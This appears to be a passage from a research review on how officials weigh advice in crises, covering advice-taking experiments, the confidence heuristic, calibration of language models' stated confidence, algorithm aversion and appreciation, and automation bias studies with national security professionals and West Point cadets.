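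Tost and colleagues argue that powerful people see an expert as a rival. Needing an expert's advice gives the expert some power, and a decision-maker who wants to keep that power may try to prove the expert wrong. In support, they found that powerful participants again gave experts more weight than novices once the researchers had made them feel cooperative towards their advisers. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, according to Many Co-Authors. The work by See and colleagues, which did not involve her, supports the general claim that power reduces advice-taking, but not the specific claim about experts.

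Anxiety appears to make people take more advice by lowering their confidence, while power appears to make them take less by raising it. These experiments do not show what happens to someone who is both anxious and powerful, as a head of government might be in the first hours of an attack. The outcome may depend on whether the leader still feels in control. Tost and colleagues define power as the sense of being able to influence what happens to others. A leader who commands an army but cannot stop the missiles already in the air may feel less powerful in this sense than on an ordinary day, and so may take more advice.

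### Narrowing under threat

*Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) gives another reason to doubt that crises make leaders defer. Drawing on research about individuals, groups and organisations, it argues that people under threat take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, while organisations concentrate control at the top. This rigidity can help when a threat resembles earlier ones, because familiar responses are then likely to work, but it is more dangerous when the threat is new. Crises in Hermann's sense come as a surprise, so familiar responses are a poor guide in many of them.

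If the thesis is right, fewer people make the decision in a crisis, and they have more power and hear fewer advisers. They need not give less weight to the advisers who remain. Suppose a minister normally consults five advisers and gives each a weight of 0.10 and her own view 0.50. In a crisis she consults only one and gives that adviser 0.40. Her own view now has more weight, at 0.60, but the remaining adviser has four times as much influence as before. She has become more rigid overall and, if that adviser deserves less than 0.40, too dependent on one source.

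Field research on companies offers some evidence against narrowing. Kämmer and colleagues report that chief executives and top managers who saw rapid change in their markets, technology or regulation sought more advice from outside their organisations, while chief executives in stable conditions tended to seek it inside. But rapid change can be an opportunity as well as a threat, and companies may have months to respond to it. This research also relies largely on managers' recollections of whom they consulted, and it rarely measures how much the advice influenced them.

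If Staw, Sandelands and Dutton are right that people under threat fall back on habit, an official who has never used an AI system is unlikely to start during an emergency. But for an official who uses one every morning, consulting it is a habit, and it may be one of the last sources they give up.

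## Why confident advisers get more weight

People usually give more weight to an adviser who sounds sure than to one who hesitates. An adviser's stated or apparent confidence can differ from how often the adviser is right. Psychologists call the match between the two calibration. When a well-calibrated adviser reports 80 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, about 80 are correct. An official who has no time to check a recommendation, and no similar crisis to compare it with, may have little to judge it by except how confident it sounds.

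### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the advisers always predicted the same direction and were both right on 18 of 24 stocks, but one was overconfident, putting the chance of a rise at 80 percent when the moderate adviser put it at 65.

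Two thirds of students said they would rather hire an overconfident financial adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The study's third experiment indicated that an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made.

These students rated advisers but did not have to use their advice. Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) measured influence more directly, by recording whether judges' answers matched their adviser's. They considered five possible predictors of a match: the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, the judge's trust in the adviser, whether the two already knew each other, and the judge's power to set the adviser's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching, but confidence was the only significant predictor in a stepwise regression, which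 adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction. This method can drop a predictor that overlaps with another, so if judges trust advisers for sounding confident, trust could matter and still drop out.

An earlier study by the same researchers, Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), also found that confident advisers were more persuasive. But Sah and colleagues point out that its advisers reported their real confidence, which tended to be higher when they were right. The advisers also earned money when the judge was right, so they had a reason to report their confidence honestly, and the judges knew this. The judges therefore had good reason to listen to the more confident advisers, so the study shows that confidence influences people but not that it misleads them.

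### When the heuristic works

Giving more weight to confident advisers is a sound heuristic if confidence tracks accuracy and advisers use the confidence scale in the same way. A judge needs that common scale to compare two strangers. With one long-standing adviser, the judge can instead learn that this adviser's "fairly sure" means about 90 percent.

Suppose two advisers estimate how many troops a neighbouring state has moved to the border. Each comes within 10,000 of the truth 70 percent of the time, and so does the judge, with independent errors. One adviser claims 70 percent confidence of being that close, and the other claims 95 percent. If errors follow a bell curve, an adviser who really was that close 95 percent of the time would have an error variance about 3.6 times smaller than the judge's. Someone who takes both advisers at their word and applies the benchmark formula will therefore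 weight them differently:

| Adviser's stated confidence | Actual success rate | Weight if the judge believes the statement | Benchmark weight | Error variance of the final judgment (judge alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95 percent | 70 percent | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Believing the overconfident adviser reduces accuracy more than ordinary discounting does, since a discounted weight of 0.30 would leave an error variance of only 0.58. The two mistakes can also offset each other. A judge who gives every adviser 60 percent of the weight that the stated confidence would justify gives the overconfident one 0.47, which is nearly right, and the honest one 0.30. An overconfident adviser can therefore improve the decisions of someone who habitually discounts advice, while an equally good adviser who is honest about uncertainty gets too little weight.

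In a yes-or-no decision, an adviser's overconfidence can reverse the outcome. Suppose the judge is 80 percent sure that no attack is coming, and is right in 80 percent of such cases. Then one of two advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, warns of an attack. Assume that attack and no attack were equally likely beforehand. If the adviser claims 70 percent confidence, the judge should put the chance of an attack at 37 percent and keep the first answer. If the adviser claims 95 percent and the judge takes the claim at face value, the adviser's odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the judge's 4 to 1, and the judge's estimate rises to 83 percent. The true chance is 37 percent in both cases, because the advisers are equally accurate.

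*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reviews evidence that both conditions often fail. Confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, but people are generally overconfident, and Van Swol and Sniezek's advisers were about 10 percent more confident than accurate. When Soll and Larrick asked pairs of participants which member was more accurate, the pairs were right only half the time but were 74 percent certain on average. Advisers also adjust the confidence they report to gain influence. In experiments by Hertz and colleagues, two advisers competed for a judge's attention, and advisers exaggerated their confidence more after the judge chose their rival. Agencies that compete for a minister's attention have a similar incentive.

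*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. Varied confidence is a sensible cue, because an adviser who is always 95 percent sure gives no sign of knowing which answers are doubtful. If reflection weakens the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of expertise, haste might strengthen it, though a reflective person in a hurry may still be sceptical.

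People also use an adviser's confidence to judge how hard the problem is. In Woo's experiments, judges often became less confident when an adviser agreed with them but sounded unsure despite seemingly clear evidence. The effect was most consistent when the adviser was an expert and the judge had been much more confident than the adviser. An official who is sure of a decision might hesitate if an AI system recommended the same course with low confidence.

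### What happens when a confident adviser is wrong

The main qualification to the heuristic is that confident advisers lose credibility when people find out they were wrong. In studies summarised by Sah and colleagues, Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. Learning of an error greatly damaged a witness's credibility if the witness had sounded confident, but less so if the witness had sounded unsure. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people assume an adviser is well calibrated until they have evidence otherwise.

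Sah and colleagues tested this by asking participants to estimate people's weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, with advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body. A confident adviser claimed 95 percent confidence on average, and a hesitant one 30 percent. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the correct answer each time. They then received advice on five more photographs, with no stated confidence and no feedback.

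Participants rated the credibility of the confident adviser who had been wrong at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant adviser who had been wrong. However, advisers' earlier confidence had no detectable effect on their influence. The weight of advice was 0.84 for advisers who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong. Five consecutive mistakes reduced an adviser's influence, but participants still moved about halfway towards the advice. This may have been reasonable, since they believed the adviser had seen better photographs.

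A second experiment, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied what they could learn about the adviser's accuracy:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free, after each photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference in the weight participants gave to confident and hesitant advisers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Without feedback, the difference was large, and accuracy had no effect. Participants gave a weight of 0.77 to advisers who were always right and 0.79 to those who were always wrong. They depended on the advice, although they had almost no way to tell which advisers were good. Sah and colleagues' formula also counts any movement away from the advice as movement towards it, so the weights may be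 slightly too high.

When participants had to buy feedback, it cost one lottery ticket, and they could earn at most two for each photograph. They checked confident advisers less often, buying feedback 0.63 times out of five on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with a hesitant adviser. Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42, while those who bought it gave both nearly the same weight (0.67 for confident advisers and 0.68 for hesitant ones). Participants chose for themselves whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

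### Why the correction needs feedback

A judge usually needs to see several outcomes to recognise an overconfident adviser. Suppose an adviser always claims 95 percent confidence, and the judge wants to know whether the adviser is right that often or only 70 percent of the time. A correct answer is weak evidence for the higher rate, because it is only slightly more likely at that rate (0.95 against 0.70). A mistake is much stronger evidence for the lower rate, because it is six times as likely at that rate (0.30 against 0.05). If the true rate is 70 percent, a judge who starts out undecided will need about ten outcomes on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the adviser is overconfident. At that rate, the adviser also has a 34 percent chance of getting the first three answers right.

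Smaller exaggerations are harder to detect. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks turned out and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that a gap of 15 percentage points may have been too small to notice. The students also seem to have had no money at stake. Whenever a stock rose, an adviser who had put the chance at 80 percent looked more accurate than one who had said 65 percent.

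An official making a fast, unprecedented decision may get no feedback before acting, and sometimes none afterwards. If an adviser is 95 percent sure that an enemy is about to attack and the government strikes first, nobody may ever learn whether the attack would have come. An adviser's record on routine questions helps somewhat, but calibration can change with the type of question. Someone who judges ordinary troop movements well may be badly overconfident about a kind of war that has not happened before.

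Without feedback, people can still compare advice with what they already believe. Woo describes experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung in which judges used their own confidence to work out how well calibrated an adviser was, almost as well as judges who received feedback. An adviser who often disagrees when the judge is certain is probably unreliable. But this test works poorly if judge and adviser tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement then makes the adviser seem more trustworthy.

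### How a language model's wording affects its users

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show how confident it is by stating a probability or using phrases such as "I am not sure". A long, fluent explanation can also make an answer seem more certain than it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to those answers, which users do not normally see. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from three models that are now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

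Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their errors that their explanations did not convey.

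In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording and length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not. They were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong.

The wording in this experiment did not depend on what the model knew, so Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the confidence expressed in the explanation (unsure, fairly sure or sure) happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases people judged the accuracy of the model's answers better, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew too little to do better than the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they overruled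 it, their answer was right in 33 percent of cases and the model's in 39 percent. An adviser that expresses its uncertainty honestly can help people recognize a doubtful answer, but they still need another source to find a better one.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people somewhere to look. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or coloured highlights on doubtful words:

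| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 percent | 56 percent | 34 percent | 66 percent |
| Score for each step | 67 percent | 32 percent | 25 percent | 65 percent |
| Highlighted words | 73 percent | No clear change | No clear change | 65 percent |

The single score for the whole answer did not clearly change agreement, checking or accuracy, though it made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also lowered people's confidence, and they reduced checking, perhaps because people felt that the diagram had already done it. Highlighted words raised agreement, although they might have been expected to encourage caution. A display of uncertainty can therefore increase reliance on a model. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select the scores for quality, and they note that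 such scores are often too high even when the answer is wrong, so better scores might have helped more. The experiment also did not record people's first judgments, so it could measure how often they agreed with the model but not how much it influenced them.

Similarly, a general warning gives users no way to tell which answers to doubt, because it applies to all of them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks of using language models for health information lowered their trust in the models, but their confidence in deciding when to rely on one stayed near 4 on a five-point scale.

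A model's confidence can also make users surer of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation had no effect on their confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied on AI advice for a planning task gained confidence in the AI and in themselves. A quarter of the plans that people submitted after receiving advice were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's text. An official could therefore adopt an AI system's proposal almost word for word and present it to colleagues with more confidence than they had before receiving the advice.

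References can make an answer persuasive too. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to trust answers that contained references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Checking references takes time, so they could be especially misleading for someone in a hurry.

### Whether models' stated confidence is calibrated

Relying on a confident model is reasonable if its confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state how likely their answers were to be right. Across all the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but only 79 percent of their answers were right.

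The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy depended on how hard the question was. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, and stated the chance that the guess was within a set number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance from official life tables. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34 percent, but their chance of being right was 10 percent. When it had to fall within 20 years, their stated confidence was 81 percent and their chance of being right was 92 percent. People show the same pattern, and it makes confidence least reliable on the hard questions for which an official is most likely to want advice.

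Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better on this test. Their confidence averaged 53.5 percent and their chance of being right averaged 54.2 percent. For the other models, the averages were 66.5 percent and 52.8 percent.

Developers use human ratings to train models, and Michael and colleagues note that models may learn to report more confidence if raters prefer assured answers. Price and Stone found that students preferred overconfident advisers, and the same preference among raters could make models overconfident.

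A later test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), included stronger models. It gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875.

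Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than calibrated guessing, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, but accuracy alone doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. It was right on 83 percent of the questions, and if it had claimed 83 percent confidence on every one, it would have had a worse score of 0.14. Its better score means that it was generally more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

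The models also differed in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on some of them. Two models that both claim 90 percent confidence may therefore differ in accuracy, and an official who compares them by stated confidence may follow the worse one. Experience with an older model may not carry over to its successor, since Flash-Lite was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in this test, and their calibration may also differ.

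Most of these questions have known answers, unlike those in an unprecedented crisis. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which used open problems in mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, and stated its chance of success on each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried to settle the other 87. For a settled and an unsettled conjecture picked at random, there is a 71 percent chance that the model had been more confident about the one it settled.

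The model's stated chances thus partly predicted which new problems it could solve. But the percentages could be inaccurate even if the ranking was good, because the order would be the same if every stated chance were twice the true one. An official could use such figures to decide which of an AI system's recommendations to check first, but not how much weight to give each one.

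## Whether officials discount AI advisers

An official who ignores an AI system's forecast may distrust machines or may discount advice from anyone. Distinguishing the two requires comparing how the official treats the same advice from a human. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Suppose an official should give an AI system's estimate a weight of 0.50 but gives it 0.20. If the official would give the same estimate from a human analyst 0.30, general discounting accounts for 0.20 of the shortfall and algorithm aversion for the other 0.10. If the analyst's estimate would also get 0.20, the whole shortfall is general discounting and the official has no algorithm aversion.

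### The same advice under two labels

In the judge-advisor experiments in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical numerical advice and changed only whether the label attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. In most of the experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, which is both a human judgment and the output of a very simple algorithm.

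| Task | Described human adviser | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' places in the music charts | 275 earlier participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether one stranger would be attracted to another | 48 earlier participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
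| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave more weight to advice each time it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, even when they were predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm label to lower the weight by 0.14, but it raised the weight by about 0.12.

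People can show algorithm appreciation and still discount an algorithm more heavily than a human adviser when its advice warrants much more weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human adviser was one person picked at random from 314, while the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. If the 314 estimates were unbiased and their errors independent, their average would have 1/314 of one person's error variance. The benchmark formula would then give 0.50 for the person and almost 1 for the algorithm, so participants fell short by 0.26 for the person and about 0.66 for the algorithm.

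The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, and people may reasonably expect an algorithm to outperform a stranger. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017) found that people preferred an expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. Officials usually compare an AI system with an experienced analyst or a military adviser, so they may not share the public's appreciation of algorithms.

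### After people see an algorithm err

The idea of algorithm aversion owes much to a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. As Logg and colleagues summarise it, participants chose between an algorithm's forecast and a human one, either their own or another participant's. They chose the algorithm less often after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate on average. They were more tolerant of human mistakes. Participants who had not seen the algorithm's record chose it at least as often as the human forecast, yet other researchers often cite the paper as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general.

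Logg and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 403 people, who had to estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers. Before estimating, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. Eighty-eight percent chose an algorithm's answer when the alternative was another participant's, and 66 percent did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own judgment, which would also make people discount human advice.

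Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, set out to test whether people would accept an algorithm's advice more readily if a human had contributed to it. In two preregistered studies, they tried to produce aversion to the algorithm by showing participants feedback that it was good but not perfect, then gave everyone the same advice under different labels. Participants still gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from a human, and adding a human contribution did not raise the weight further.

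Darrah's results may be compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because a small loss of trust can reverse a person's choice between two forecasts. Suppose a person's error variance is 1 and they think the algorithm's is 0.9. They should choose the algorithm if they must pick one, and give it a weight of 0.53 if they can combine the two. If a few visible mistakes raise their estimate of the algorithm's error variance to 1.1, they should choose their own forecast, but the algorithm's weight should fall only to 0.48. The same loss of trust can therefore appear as a rejection in a study that offers a choice and as a small adjustment in a judge-advisor experiment.

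The evidence on visible errors is mixed. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people penalised bad advice slightly more when they thought it came from an algorithm. But officials often have no errors to react to. Logg and colleagues note that the accuracy of some forecasts, such as those about conflicts between nations, may not become clear for years. An official using a new AI system on an unprecedented problem is therefore closer to the participants who had seen no record of the algorithm's performance.

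### National security professionals

The most direct evidence on officials comes from the fourth experiment by Logg and colleagues. With help from a US government employee, they recruited 70 national security professionals through mailing lists. Most were government employees or contractors, all but three were men, and their average age was 46. The comparison group was 301 people from an online platform. Logg and colleagues treat the professionals as experts in geopolitical forecasting, though the professionals rated how often they made forecasts at work at only 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the online group.

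Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three future events. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Half the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The rest was labeled as coming from another person for the photograph, and from the average of forecasters in a large public tournament for the events. The advice for the photograph was 163 pounds, one pound too low. The table gives the advice on the three forecasts, with its Brier score. Logg and colleagues add up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2, and lower scores are better.

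| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 | 20 percent | No (it delivered 76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12 percent | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom formally begins leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54 percent | Yes, on March 29 | 0.42 |

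The online group gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advisers. The professionals heavily discounted both, giving them less than the 0.30 weight that Logg and colleagues take as typical. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from human advisers, but the professionals were less accurate than the online group when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm.

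That conclusion depends on very few outcomes. Anyone who adopted all three forecasts would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Without the question on sanctions, the advice would have averaged 0.25. The United States imposed those sanctions two days before the deadline, and if it had waited three more days, the advice would have looked excellent. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so one bad score does not show that a forecast was unreasonable, but three forecasts are too few to establish how much accuracy officials lose by discounting advice.

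The weights the professionals gave the advice still look too low. Under the benchmark formula, a judge should give advice a weight below 0.30 only if the judge's error variance is less than about 43 percent of the adviser's. The professionals' final forecasts were no better than the online group's under either label, so there is no sign that the professionals were that much more accurate than the advice, which was the average of many tournament forecasters.

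The professionals in this experiment gave algorithmic advice less weight than the online group did, but they gave human advice little weight too. They therefore showed no clear aversion to algorithms, though they lacked the public's preference for them. Only 61 of the professionals answered all four questions, and each saw only one type of label, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. It also took place before chatbots became common, and participants knew almost nothing about the algorithm.

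Some professionals discount algorithms less than this. The general practitioners who estimated cancer risk, for example, gave an algorithm a weight of 0.54. But the more experienced pathologists relied on AI less than their juniors did, so experience, or the confidence that comes with it, may matter more than holding a government job.

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) examined why experts might resist AI systems in particular. Hood, who worked for the US agency that analyses maps and satellite images, ran two sets of experiments on how people work with AI recommendations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the system explained more of its reasoning, but those who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

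The professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to receive, whichever level they picked, and they disliked the system less. This may be because choosing gave them some control over it. Those who received fuller explanations reported relying on the AI more, but their decisions showed no such increase. Officials' own reports may therefore be a poor measure of how much AI advice influences them. Hood compared only different forms of AI recommendation, so the experiments cannot show whether the self-described experts would have been just as reluctant to take a human colleague's advice.

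### Automation bias and aircraft identification

Armed forces worry more about automation bias, in which people wrongly defer to a machine, than about people discounting its advice. Automation bias includes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An official who waits for a warning system to report an attack risks an error of omission, but almost all the experiments on advice measure only errors of commission.

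Military personnel with little time and lives at stake may either accept a machine's mistake or overrule its correct answer, and both errors have led to real accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemy targets, killing three people. The automated identification system failed, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

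Horowitz and Kahn tested both possibilities with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures without a time limit. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still being tested and trained. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right, so its accuracy did not depend on how the adviser was described.

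People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after seeing advice. They switched more often for the human analyst when both advisers were well tested, and more often for the AI when both were still in testing. The experiment therefore does not show whether the public generally prefers AI advice to human advice. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched about 24 percent of the time for a well-tested human and 20 percent for a well-tested AI. The difference is small, but it points towards aversion to AI among participants who are more like trained personnel than the average respondent is.

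In the last five rounds, participants had less time and more of the aircraft was hidden. Switching rose by 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser and 4.1 points with a human one. Time pressure and difficulty together seem to have increased the use of advice by about the same amount for both advisers. The harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or boredom may also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the shorter time limit from that of the hidden features.

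Horowitz and Kahn emphasise a different result, that people with a little background in AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other factors, they estimate a switching rate of 20 percent for people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a shift from aversion to automation bias, and then to appropriate use, as people's background in AI increases. But a high switching rate need not reflect bias. They also fitted the curve only to cases with an AI adviser, so it cannot show whether well-informed people discount only machines or all advisers. Logg and colleagues found that people who said they understood algorithms took less advice overall, when advice from algorithms and humans was combined.

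### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become army officers. Of the 529 cadets in a compulsory course on international relations, 236 completed the experiment for a little course credit. The comparison group was the 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

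| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Switching rate reported in the text | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Switching rate in the summary tables | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with an AI adviser | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
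| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with an AI adviser | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The switching rates in the text should match those in the tables, but they are about half as large, and the paper does not explain why. The tables probably use the same definition as the original survey, whose full sample also had a rate of 0.23. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups still holds. However, it is unclear whether advice changed 6 or 14 percent of cadets' answers.

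By the measure in the text, cadets switched almost equally often for AI and human advisers (0.065 and 0.061). They switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those described as still in testing (0.085 and 0.046), while the young, educated public switched about equally often for both (0.117 and 0.114). Like the national security professionals, the cadets seem to have discounted advice from humans and AI alike. They also gave more weight to advisers described as well tested, which is sensible even though the description was uninformative in this experiment. In practice, this would make them vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates how well it has tested a system.

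Cadets treated the AI and the human analyst alike, even though they were more skeptical of AI's accuracy than the public was. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans on balance, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible. But the cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. The public got 52 percent right in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would get 50 percent, so many of them could barely do the task.

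If the errors of judge and adviser are independent, and friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, a judge who disagrees with an adviser should side with whoever is right more often. If participants believed that a well-tested AI was right 70 percent of the time, someone with the public's average accuracy should have switched at every disagreement, and someone with the cadets' average accuracy should never have switched. By that standard, the public switched too rarely. Automation bias would be an odd name for their behaviour, because they had almost nothing better to go on, although in the easy rounds they could in principle have checked the aircraft against a guide.

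Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the easy rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusting for practice accuracy, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. Cadets still followed the advice less often than the public, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. But the practice score is a crude measure of skill, because it is out of five and luck alone can produce a two or a four. Judging by how much the public's scores varied, roughly three quarters of that variation was luck, so adjusting for the score removes only part of any real difference in ability.

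The same model provides little evidence that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. People with a stronger background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for group membership. Something else about West Point could explain the difference, such as selective admission, general military training or more effort on a task that resembles the cadets' future work. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

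The figures for algorithm aversion are even harder to interpret. By these figures, cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, much more often than they followed wrong advice, but the denominator seems to include every easy round with an AI adviser. For cadets that was 516 rounds, of which about 258 would have had correct advice. If cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, about 200 of their first answers in those 258 rounds were already right and matched the AI's, leaving only about 60 that the advice could have corrected. Yet the paper counts 229 cases of aversion, so most of them must be rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed and the cadet had no reason to switch.

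Both groups' figures fall just below 50 percent because the advice was correct about half the time and people seldom switched. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether people distrust algorithms. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure, credited to Schemmer and colleagues, would be how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. Without it, the cadets' lower rate of automation bias could mean that they recognised bad advice, or only that they resisted all advice.

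The two groups also differ in ways that matching by age and education does not remove. The public respondents answered in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022, but people's expectations of it may have changed more. The public respondents came from nine countries, and 57 percent of them were women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets.

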